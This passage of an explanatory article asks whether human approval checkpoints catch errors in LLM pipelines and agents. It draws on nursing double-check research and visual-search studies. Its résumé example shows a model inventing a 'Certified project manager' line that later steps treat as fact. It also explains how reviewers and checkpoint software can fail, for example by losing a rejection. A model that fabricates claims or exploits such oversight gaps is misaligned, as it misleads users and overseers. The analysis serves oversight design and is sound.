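# Do human validation checkpoints catch errors in multi-step LLM pipelines?

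## What is a human checkpoint, and what must it do to catch an error?

A human validation checkpoint is a point where an automated process stops until a person approves, corrects or rejects something. Developers now build these checkpoints into many systems based on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that produce text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. They hope the person will find the model's mistakes before they do harm. Having a person there doesn't ensure this, because catching a mistake also depends on what passes through the checkpoint and what the person can do about it.

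### Pipelines and agents

A pipeline splits a task into steps, with the output of one model call or tool becoming the input of the next. A tool is ordinary software that the system can run, such as a web search or a database query. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls the simplest form "prompt chaining" and gives the example of writing marketing copy and then translating it.

A service that prepares people for job interviews might use a three-step pipeline. In step one, a model rewrites the candidate's résumé to suit a job advertisement. In step two, a model writes interview questions based on the new résumé. The candidate answers them, and in step three a model gives feedback on the answers. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested this kind of pipeline experimentally.

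Suppose the advertisement asks for a project-management certificate and the candidate has none. The model in step one, prompted to make the résumé fit, adds the line "Certified project manager". Step two then produces the question "Which methods from your certification did you use when a project ran late?" The candidate, a little puzzled, tells a story about a late project and mentions no certificate. The feedback in step three is that the answer should draw more on the candidate's certified training. Somebody could have checked the claim when it was first added, but by step three it is treated as fact. Takano continues the example to a real interview with an employer who believes the line. Steps two and three each followed their prompts using the résumé they received, and nothing in it distinguished the invented line from the true ones.

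In this service the developer fixed the order of the steps in advance. Anthropic calls this arrangement a "workflow" and uses "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. An agent with the goal "get me ready for this job" might search for news about the employer, rewrite the résumé, search again, and then try to email the application. Each output still feeds the next step, so an invented certificate can pass through just as easily, but the developer cannot know beforehand how many steps there will be, or which. The rule "stop after step one" can work for a fixed pipeline, but an agent needs a rule based on kinds of action, such as "stop before any email goes out".

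Ordinary code can also check the output of one step before the next begins. This is called a deterministic check because it gives the same result every time it runs on the same input. It can confirm that a rewritten résumé fits on two pages, or that every employer it names also appears in the original. It is much less useful for judging whether "led a team" is a fair paraphrase of "coordinated a team", so developers turn to people for questions like that.

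### Three kinds of checkpoint

At a checkpoint, work waits for a person's decision, whereas an agent under supervision carries on unless someone stops it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the software-hosting company Cloudflare, describes approval gates that can hold a task for months, though it advises developers to set a time limit after which the system passes the request to someone else or rejects it.

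One kind of stop is the approval prompt, which asks a person to say yes or no to a single action that an agent is about to take. LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, offers a component that compares each proposed tool call with a list of tools that need permission. If the tool is on the list, the component halts the run and saves its state until a person approves the call, edits it, or rejects it with a comment. If the tool's purpose is to ask the user a question, the person can also reply directly. Developers can add a rule about the details of a call, so that only some calls to a listed tool go to the reviewer and the rest run without review. In the résumé example, the prompt might read "Send email to the employer, one attachment?" The person can judge from this whether the email should go to that address, but cannot check the certificate, which is inside the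 attachment.

A person can also review an intermediate product, which is the output of one step before the next step uses it. Documentation that LangChain published in 2025 lists this separately from approving or rejecting an action. The system pauses before or after a step chosen in advance, and the person edits the material that will go forward. In Takano's experiment, the pipeline halted in this way, and a reviewer corrected the text against a list of the candidate's real qualifications before it went on to the next step. A reviewer who strikes out the certificate at this point also keeps it from reaching the question and the feedback, since neither exists yet.

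Sign-off on the finished work comes last. A familiar example in programming is the pull request, a set of proposed changes that is reviewed before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users of the company's coding agent to check its pull requests thoroughly before merging them. In projects that require approvals, the approval of the person who asked the agent for the work does not count, so someone else must approve it. For the interview service, sign-off would mean that a careers adviser reads the résumé, the questions and the feedback together before the candidate relies on any of them. The adviser would have more context than at any earlier point, but would also have more to read.

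Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, has all of these. It lets people edit the plan before it runs, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and presents a final answer with a summary of the process for them to verify. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied it with users.

An "approved" mark in a log no longer proves that a person looked at the work. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a project can let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The setting is off by default, but where a team turns it on, the rule "one approval before merging" may be satisfied without a human checkpoint.

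### The four parts of a catch

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users "must find and define the problem" before they can correct an agent. To do this, users depend on the trace, the record of steps and reasons that the system displays. Their point can be broken down into four conditions for a checkpoint to stop an error: the error must be visible in what the reviewer sees, and the reviewer must notice it, judge it to be an error, and correct it before the next step uses it. Any of these conditions can fail even when the other three are met.

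Visibility is the easiest to overlook, because a reviewer can see the faulty words without being able to see that they are wrong. "Certified project manager" is a good line in a résumé. If it misstates the original, a reviewer who has only the new version can't tell, although the candidate could from memory. Omissions are even harder to see. If the original said "basic Spanish" and the rewrite says "Spanish", the error is a missing word, and rereading the new text won't reveal it.

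The reviewer must also notice the error. Even with both versions side by side, they may skim past one added line among forty. Fatigue, time pressure and the expectation that all is well can each make this more likely.

A reviewer who notices the line must still decide whether it is an error. The candidate may have supplied the certificate in a form the reviewer has not seen, or "certified" may overstate a weekend course. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can lead the reviewer to accept the line despite doubts. Earlier, it can keep them from checking the original at all. A reviewer can also introduce an error by deleting the mention of a real certificate because they doubt it.

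A correction must reach the next step before that step runs. If step two has already written its questions from the old résumé, deleting the line from the file won't change them. Software can also lose a correction. LangChain warns that the rule for deciding whether a call needs review runs again when the agent resumes, and that if the result differs the second time, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, "even a reject". The company also advises reviewers to edit proposed calls sparingly, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and perhaps run the tool several times.

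Because the parts come one after another, their chances multiply. Write *v* for the probability that an error is visible, *n* for the probability that the reviewer notices a visible error, *j* for the probability that they judge a noticed one correctly, and *c* for the probability that their correction takes effect in time. Then

P(detected) = *v* × *n* × *j*, and P(corrected) = *v* × *n* × *j* × *c*.

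If each part of the checkpoint works 90% of the time, as it would with a conscientious reviewer and decent software, the checkpoint detects about 73% of errors and corrects about 66%. A checkpoint can do no better than its weakest part. If half of the errors don't show in the material under review, even a reviewer with flawless attention and judgement detects only half.

### Counting catches and misses

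Three quantities describe how a checkpoint performs. The catch rate is the share of the errors present at the checkpoint that the reviewer detects. A residual error is an error still in the work afterwards. A false rejection is correct work that the reviewer blocks or changes. Suppose that 100 rewritten résumés reach a reviewer and that 20 of them contain one error each (the numbers are invented, and every detected error also gets corrected):

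| | Reviewer blocks or corrects | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with an error | 14 (caught) | 6 (residual errors) | 20 |
| Correct résumé | 4 (false rejections) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Six errors remain among the 82 résumés the reviewer passed, or about 7%. The false rejection rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

None of these figures can substitute for the others. A reviewer who approved everything would have no false rejections and would be right about 80 résumés in 100, but would catch no errors. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but would be useless, because the 80 correct résumés would be rejected too. A company can read the approval rate, here 82%, directly from its logs, but it can't tell from that rate how many errors were caught unless it also knows how many of the approved résumés were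 wrong.

Real outputs often contain several errors, so the catch rate depends heavily on what is counted. A reviewer who removes five of six fabricated claims from a résumé has a catch rate of 83% if errors are counted, but 0% if error-free résumés are counted. Some studies record only the errors that reviewers corrected, which is a stricter measure than detection because reviewers must also fix the errors they notice.

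### One checker or two

A single check is one that a person makes alone. In the interview service, one adviser compares the new résumé with the original and releases it.

In a primed double-check, a second person checks the work after hearing or seeing the first person's answer. For example, a second adviser reviews a résumé already marked with a colleague's approval.

In an independent double-check, two people check the same items without seeing each other's answers. For example, two advisers each list the unsupported lines and compare their lists only after both have finished.

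Software that requires two approvals does not determine which of the two kinds of double-check takes place. Cloudflare's sample code for sensitive operations counts approvals from different people until it reaches the required number, but does nothing to hide the first approval from the second approver. Anyone who reviews a model's output is also primed in a sense, because they have the model's answer in front of them before they start.

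### Why checkpoints are so common, and what EU law requires

Checkpoints are easy to add, often in a few lines of configuration. Cloudflare's guide lists four reasons to use them: compliance with regulations that may require human approval, safety in operations such as payments and deletions, quality ("Human review catches errors AI might miss"), and trust, because users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions. The safety and quality benefits depend on the share of errors reviewers catch, for which the guide gives no figure. A checkpoint that catches very few errors may still serve compliance and trust for years.

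The most prominent legal rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. It mostly leaves the form of oversight open, provided that the measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under paragraph 4(b), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must be provided to users in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" its output, which the law calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stop the system. Awareness is a modest requirement, and the Article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

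Whether the interview service would count as high-risk depends on who uses it. In the examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a tool that scores applicants' answers to decide whom an employer invites to interview is high-risk, but a tool that suggests changes to a candidate's CV and shows them only to the candidate is not.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains that this was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to both the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database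 of law, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 prescribes a checkpoint in the strict sense. It concerns remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of comparing faces from a stadium's cameras with a database after an incident (unlocking one's own phone does not count). Nobody may act on such a match until two or more people who are competent, trained and authorised to check it have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. "Separately" suggests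 an independent double-check, but the Article does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict.

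## Does a second check by another person catch more errors in hospitals?

The EU's rule on biometric matches is based on the assumption that a second person will find mistakes the first one missed. Hospitals have relied on the same assumption for decades, and many require two nurses to verify a medicine before the patient receives it, especially if the wrong dose would be dangerous. Researchers can test whether the second nurse makes a difference because a large hospital gives thousands of doses a day and keeps charts of what each patient should have received.

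Researchers measure the effect of a second check in two ways. On a working ward, nobody knows how many errors were present before the check, so researchers compare the residual errors that reached patients after one nurse checked the dose with those that did after two nurses checked it. In a simulation, researchers plant the errors themselves (seeded errors), so they can calculate the catch rate directly. The two methods have given rather different answers.

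### Thirteen studies, three of them good

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the research up to October 2018. They found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often nurses did it, and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one recorded only whether nurses did the checks. No study measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking lowers error rates.

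In the favourable study, observers watched nurses in a Finnish hospital give 1,058 doses to 122 adults. Nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and the odds of an error were less than half as high for those doses as for the rest (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). But nobody assigned the checks at random, and the doses that went without one may have differed in other ways, for example because the ward was busy.

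Koyama and colleagues also describe two randomised trials on real wards, and rate both as only fair. In the larger, from 1992, two geriatric wards in Australia switched between single and double checks while a third double-checked throughout. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the hospital recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one fewer error in about 1,160 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports that the trial's researchers doubted the difference mattered clinically. Other studies put errors at 20% to 25% of doses, far above the recorded rates, so the charts and voluntary incident reports used in 1992 probably showed only a small part of the errors.

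The other trial covered 5,238 insulin injections on five hospital units in the United States. Double-checking appeared to reduce the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.72), but the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the same nurses giving many of the injections (0.85, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.21). The double-checking nurses also reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers searched medical records for the single-checking nurses' errors. This difference would tend to make the double-checking nurses look more accurate.

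In the studies that measured how often nurses follow the rule, they double-checked between 52% and 97% of administrations. Nurses can double-check most administrations and still skip important steps. In the third good study, observers at a British children's hospital divided each of 2,000 administrations into 15 steps. Nurses double-checked 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although a child's dose often depends on weight and the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioids, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

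*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a newer review, points out that a second signature does not show that the second nurse worked independently. Only three of Koyama's 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none compared error rates between the two.

### What nurses did on nine wards in Sydney

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) recorded what kind of check each dose received. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They noted what the nurses prepared and gave, without access to the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know how many nurses had checked each dose then compared these notes with the charts to identify errors.

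Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy included a flow chart and stressed that the nurses should not tell each other what they expected to find. Nurses checked only 36 of these doses (1%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed rather than independent double-check, and 231 got an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, the second nurse made no detectable difference. There were about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The interval is wide because only 231 doses went without a full double-check. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but one as large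 as the Finnish result seems unlikely. Independent checks were too rare for the researchers to tell whether they work.

The result on primed checks may matter most for LLM checkpoints, because a person reviewing a model's draft is primed in much the same way as the second nurse on these wards.

Under the policy, nurses could decide whether to get a second check for the remaining 1,577 doses, which included creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. The 416 doses they chose to have checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the lower error rate.

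The second checks that nurses asked for may look more effective than they were, because the nurses chose which doses to have checked and may have chosen ones that were less likely to go wrong anyway. They asked for a check more often when they weren't doing something else at the same time. The analysis adjusts for that, but it can't adjust for unrecorded differences such as how careful each nurse was. A careful nurse may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that clinical judgement deserves more study, since a check may work when a nurse wants one.

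Selection could also have biased the comparison the other way. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a second check, perhaps because they were unsure. If they asked about the harder doses, the comparison understates how much the second check helped them. The study also doesn't firmly establish that voluntary checks do better than mandatory ones, because the confidence intervals for 0.71 and 0.89 overlap considerably.

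### Simulations with planted errors

Random assignment avoids selection bias. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Of the pairs using a single check, 9% detected the wrong dose and 54% the wrong vial, compared with 33% and 100% of those using a double check.

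These differences are large, but the groups were very small. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught the dose error, against two of the 22 single-checking pairs, and the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.90 to 27.74. A value above 1 favours the double-check here, because the researchers counted detections. For the vial error the interval runs from 1.0 to 408.5, which is too wide to give a hospital much idea of how much benefit to expect. The comparison is also flawed because the double-checking pairs gave insulin while the single-checking pairs gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin under either rule. On the other hand, four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which would tend to make the groups look more alike.

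Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) suggest that detecting the wrong dose called for a different kind of thinking than detecting the wrong vial. A nurse can find a wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription, but needs professional knowledge to see that the prescribed dose is wrong.

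Westbrook's group published a larger trial in March 2026, this time with truly independent double-checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair did both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order, with sets of medicines that contained seeded errors. Over 1,160 administrations, the nurses had 640 chances to detect an error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double-checks (interval 1% to 21%).

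The nurses missed about 34 errors in 100 with a single check and 22 with a double-check, a reduction of about a third. This is probably the best evidence so far that a second person can catch more errors, but pairs of nurses still missed more than one error in five when they double-checked as intended.

The benefit depended heavily on experience:

| Nurses | Caught by single check | Caught by independent double-check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
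|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Double-checking helped experienced nurses a lot but had no measurable benefit for early-career nurses. The two intervals barely overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps more surprisingly, the early-career nurses did better than the experienced nurses when each worked alone.

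The researchers also looked for social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. They compared how many errors nurses caught when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. A first checker has had no help yet, so a lower score in that role suggests that knowing about the second check makes a nurse less thorough. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. They caught 73% alone, which implies roughly 58% as first checkers. The second nurse then had to add 15 percentage points for the double-check to match a single check, but the pair caught only 67%. Nurses might also catch fewer errors as first checkers because they hurry when a colleague is waiting.

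Nurses in a simulation know that researchers are watching them, and they may expect to find errors. The simulation also gave them conditions that a ward may not. In the opinion article *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) writes that nurses overwhelmingly thought independent double-checks were unfeasible on a busy ward. That fits with the 1% that observers saw in Sydney. The trial shows what independent checks can do, but not whether a hospital could get its nurses to perform them.

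### An intensive care unit that dropped the rule

One hospital in Michigan stopped requiring double-checks. Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, followed its 24-bed children's intensive care unit for 40 months spanning the change. In that time, nurses gave 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines to 4,417 patients. The rate of reported medication errors did not differ significantly between double and single checks (*p* = 0.49), and neither did deaths or length of stay.

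An earlier paper from the same hospital, *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021), reported that the error rate for these medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year of single-checking. This drop may have been chance, since the longer analysis found no significant difference.

This before-and-after study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes at the time. Staff attended sessions about the weaknesses of double-checking, and the share who favoured single checks rose from 58% to 91%. The hospital's software also no longer required a second nurse's signature to unlock the computer, a step that had delayed both the medicine and the nurse. Any of these changes could have improved the remaining check. The pilot left out chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, so its results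 don't extend to those.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) offers another explanation for the lack of any difference. Computers now do most dose calculations, and barcode scanning often serves as a second check. If that explains the result, the second nurse may have been redundant in this unit but would still be useful in one without scanners.

A more basic problem is that the study counted only reported errors. Without the second nurse, some errors she would have found may go unnoticed and unreported, so the reported rate could stay flat while the real rate rose. A non-significant difference also doesn't show that the two methods are equally safe, particularly against very rare errors. The study gives hospitals considering the same change some reassurance that no large rise in deaths followed, but it can't show how many errors the second nurse was catching.

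Similar doubts apply to evidence from a cancer centre in Singapore that dropped its mandatory checks. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards.

### Where the figure of 95% comes from

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises on preventing medication errors, defends the selective use of double-checks in hospitals. Its *Independent Double Checks* (2019) states that independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors and can therefore reduce an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. If 10% of doses are wrong and the check misses 5% of those, 0.5% of doses are still wrong.

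The 95% comes from two pharmacy studies. One tracked dispensing errors, and in the other, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Before changing their own rule, Konwinski and colleagues reviewed the research ISMP cited and found that none of it took place on a nursing unit. ISMP's list of studies also includes much lower detection rates, including 58% in anaesthesia and the 33% that Douglass and colleagues found for wrong doses.

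It makes a considerable difference which figure one uses. Suppose that 100 doses in every 1,000 contain an error before anyone checks them:

| Type of check | Catch rate | Errors left in 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy double-check, cited by ISMP | 95% | 5 |
| Independent double-check, 2026 simulation | 77.7% | 22 |
| Single check, 2026 simulation | 66.3% | 34 |
| Double-check for a wrong dose, Douglass and colleagues | 33% | 67 |

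With the 77.7% catch rate from the 2026 trial, an error rate of 1 in 10 falls to about 1 in 45. Even this overstates the second nurse's effect, because two nurses achieved that catch rate together. ISMP's estimate instead assumes that the second check removes 95% of the errors left after the first person's work. Neither estimate applies to most doses on wards like those in Sydney, where 1% of mandated checks are independent.

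In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* (2019), ISMP also disputed the conclusions of Koyama's review. It counts both of the good comparative studies as favourable, while Koyama and colleagues count only one. They differ over the trial with 43 pairs of nurses, in which double-checking pairs found each error more often, but the result for the wrong dose could have been chance. ISMP has a point, because a trial that small could easily miss a real benefit. Its non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against double-checking.

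However, ISMP overstates the evidence when it says that all seven studies that tested for an effect showed a reduction in errors. In one of them, covering 12 rural hospitals, nine out of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 out of 23 with a single check. These figures are shares of a small number of errors, not error rates, so they don't prove that double-checks are ineffective, but they hardly support double-checking either.

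ISMP's second argument is that more than half of the studies tested rules covering all types of medicine, while it recommends double-checks only for a small selection of the riskiest drugs and tasks. It advises against requiring them for every high-alert drug (one that can do serious harm if misused) or for every child. It thinks nurses will do a few well-placed checks properly but rush if there are many.

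A second check by another person plausibly catches more errors, but there is little evidence that it does. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 units in Italy. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of high-alert drugs only, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 that double-checked the preparation of every drug and nine of the 24 with no second check. If the checks explained these differences, the units with no second check should have reported that many errors most often. More likely, some units introduced selective checks because they'd had errors, or the units that think hardest about risk also report more. The survey relied on the units' own reports and did not adjust for other differences between them.

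### The dispute over mandatory checks

Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Westbrook says hospitals took the idea of redundancy from engineering in the 1960s without testing whether it worked for people giving medicines, and that the checks take up nursing time that could do more good elsewhere.

The Sydney study supports this position well because it measured the checks that nurses actually do. The simulation fits the position less well, since double-checks in it caught more errors than single checks. In the opinion article, Westbrook puts a nurse's chance of finding a seeded error 10% lower in a pair than alone. A reader could easily take this to mean that two nurses catch fewer errors than one, but the figure makes sense only as a comparison of individual nurses. The article later reports the gain for experienced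 nurses.

Westbrook and ISMP largely agree about most medicines, since neither wants nurses to double-check everything. They disagree about the most dangerous drugs, where ISMP would keep required checks and Westbrook would rely on the nurse's judgement. ISMP's case depends on wards managing to do independent checks when only a few are required, which none of these studies tested. It also depends on double-checks preventing rare catastrophes. Koyama and colleagues put the share of administration errors that cause actual harm at about 1% to 4%, so a trial would need an enormous number of doses to show whether they do.

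Some health systems are moving away from routine double-checking. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces A$5 million for a national programme, led by Westbrook, in Australian children's hospitals, where policy requires two nurses to verify 70% to 90% of medicines. In Britain, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to replace routine double-checks with single checks in six services across three National Health Service trusts. Newly qualified and agency nurses can still ask a colleague about specific points, such as a difficult calculation. Observers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change, so the study won't rely on reported errors alone. This first study has no control group and is meant to test whether the change is workable before a randomised trial.

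## Why do second checkers miss errors?

In the 2026 simulation trial, pairs of nurses who checked medicines separately, as hospital policy intends, still missed about 22% of planted errors. Second checkers sometimes miss errors because they trust a colleague too readily or leave the work to someone else. The errors may also be rare or hard for anyone to see, which affects any reviewer, including one checking a language model's work.

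### Deference to a trusted colleague

A second checker must be willing to believe that the first one is wrong. Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) drew on 991 reports of drug errors and 40 in-depth interviews with health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Errors had got through double-checks, but the follow-up did not appear to examine how the checks had failed. Most interviewees discussed double-checking at length and thought it was inconsistent. Armitage grouped the problems they described under deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

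Second checkers can defer to a colleague even when neither outranks the other. *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2012) recounts interviews in which a new employee might defer to an experienced one, but staff also deferred to colleagues who were quick at calculations. Deferring is reasonable for any one dose because the quick colleague is usually right, but the second person then skips the arithmetic that could have exposed a rare error.

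A deferential checker may see an error and say nothing. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that junior nurses might hesitate to question what a senior has prepared. But in the Swiss survey behind *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 90% of 274 nurses agreed that they can criticise a colleague who is inattentive during a check. All of this evidence comes from staff reports about themselves and each other, so it makes deference a plausible cause but doesn't show how many errors it lets through.

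### Leaving it to the other person

Social loafing can affect both people in a double-check. Each may take less care because a colleague will check the dose next or has already checked it. On a ward, this can look like what Armitage calls "automatic processing", where two people stand together and one reads out the items while the other nods.

About 95% of the Swiss nurses felt reassured that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and about half agreed that double-checking divides responsibility. Only 15% said they sometimes rely too much on the second person, but 30% said some of their colleagues do. People may be reluctant to admit the habit in themselves, although a few careless colleagues on each ward could also explain the gap.

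The best measurement still comes from the 2026 trial, in which early-career nurses caught fewer errors as first checkers than when they worked alone. Haste might explain that drop, but priming can't, because a first checker hasn't heard anyone else's answer.

### Seeing the first answer

Checkers who know what answer to expect tend to see it, even when the recorded answer is different. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column in a Canadian pharmacy journal, reprints a case in which a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist also calculated 0.068 mL, then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. *Double-Checking* attributes this to confirmation bias, which makes people see what they expect and overlook what contradicts it.

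The second pharmacist did the calculation independently and got it right. The check failed at the comparison, when he looked for his own number on the screen and thought he saw it. A reviewer who works out what a model's output should be can make the same mistake if the output is nearly right.

More often, the second person does no separate work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the simulation of giving morphine, only 29% of the 86 pairs looked at the original prescription and the drug during the double-check. In the other pairs, the second person had no way to tell whether their colleague had misread the prescription, however attentive they were.

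Hospital News (2006) reports that checkers are more likely to miss an error when they know the earlier calculation or check alongside the person who did it. It refers to "studies" without describing them, and no study in Koyama's review tested this. The strongest evidence that a wrong first answer misleads the second person comes from experiments in which a machine supplied the first answer.

### Interruptions and lack of time

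A double-check needs two people at the same time, and on a busy ward one of them usually has to stop doing something else. A third of the Swiss nurses said they often felt distracted from their own work when a colleague called them to a check. The second check can therefore cause errors in the checker's other work, which would not show up in a study of only the checked doses. In the 2026 trial, independent double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

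*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles across countries: interruptions, high workload, crowded medication rooms, no second nurse available, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. These studies mostly explain why nurses skip a check or cut it short, and provide less evidence on how many errors a tired or interrupted nurse misses while checking. In a pipeline, skipped checks and errors missed during a check are hard to tell apart from the logs, because a reviewer who is short of time can click "approve" in a second and leave the same record as one who read everything.

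### Errors that seldom occur

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even when they can search for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in visual search in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

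One explanation is that after hundreds of displays without a target, searchers give up sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Some of the laboratory misses may also be hasty key presses, because searchers who can correct their last response catch some of their own mistakes.

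Hasty key presses are a less convincing explanation when experts miss cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case as a test. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session that they knew was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session, so those seven were not too faint to see.

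Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the session knew that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, and that the pattern matches the laboratory results. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible, because everyone would notice if half of a clinic's mammograms suddenly showed cancer.

Checkers are also more likely to miss a rare kind of error, even when other kinds are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often corrects a model's clumsy phrasing may still overlook the one certificate it invents in a thousand résumés.

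When checks are done in sequence, this effect probably lowers the second checker's catch rate. If 10% of doses are wrong and the first nurse catches two-thirds of the errors, only 3% to 4% of the doses that reach the second nurse are wrong. A reviewer's catch rate should also fall when a better model replaces a worse one. But a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors remain. With the 2005 figures, searchers looking at 10,000 displays would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at 50% prevalence and 30 of 100 targets at 1% prevalence.

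Adding a second person doesn't reliably reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group later tried having two searchers work together, which did not improve the detection of rare targets. Teams can still help in other searches, such as a simulated baggage-screening task in which groups made far fewer errors than individuals. All these experiments used images, and the size of the effect may be different for someone reading text or code.

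### When the first worker is a machine

Automation bias combines several of these causes. The reviewer sees the machine's answer first, may regard the machine as the better calculator, and usually finds that it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's influential explanation, which is that people have limited attention and give less of it to a system that seems reliable. The paper adds that the fluent explanations LLMs give with their advice make it more credible.

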